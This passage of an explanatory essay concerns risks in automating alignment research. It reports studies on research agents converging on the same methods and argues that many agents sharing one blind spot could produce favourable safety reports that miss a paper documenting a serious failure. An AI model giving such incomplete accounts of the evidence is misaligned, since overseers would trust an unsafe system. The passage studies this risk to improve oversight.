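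Missing a few papers might do little harm in this kind of work, because the agents can test their ideas and keep those that raise the score. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents ideas from experienced researchers did not improve results. Agents that started with five different human ideas soon converged on similar methods. When agents worked on sycophancy without such guidance, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from the dominant literature.

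Missing papers could matter more when there is no reliable test. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues had a language model search the web and reject ideas it considered too predictable. If this search missed an earlier paper with the same idea, experiments on the method's effectiveness would not reveal the omission.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could lead people to trust an unsafe AI system, even if the agents doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that agents with the same training and data may make the same mistakes, so their results provide less independent evidence than they seem to. They also list tasks that people find hard to supervise, including judging whether a body of research is broad enough.

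Filtering by label could make both problems worse, although Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss labels. Suppose 100 agents filter the same collection by label to investigate whether a safety method works. If the one paper reporting a serious failure has a blank label, none of them will find it through that search. Their 100 favourable reports could look like strong evidence, even though every agent missed the same paper.
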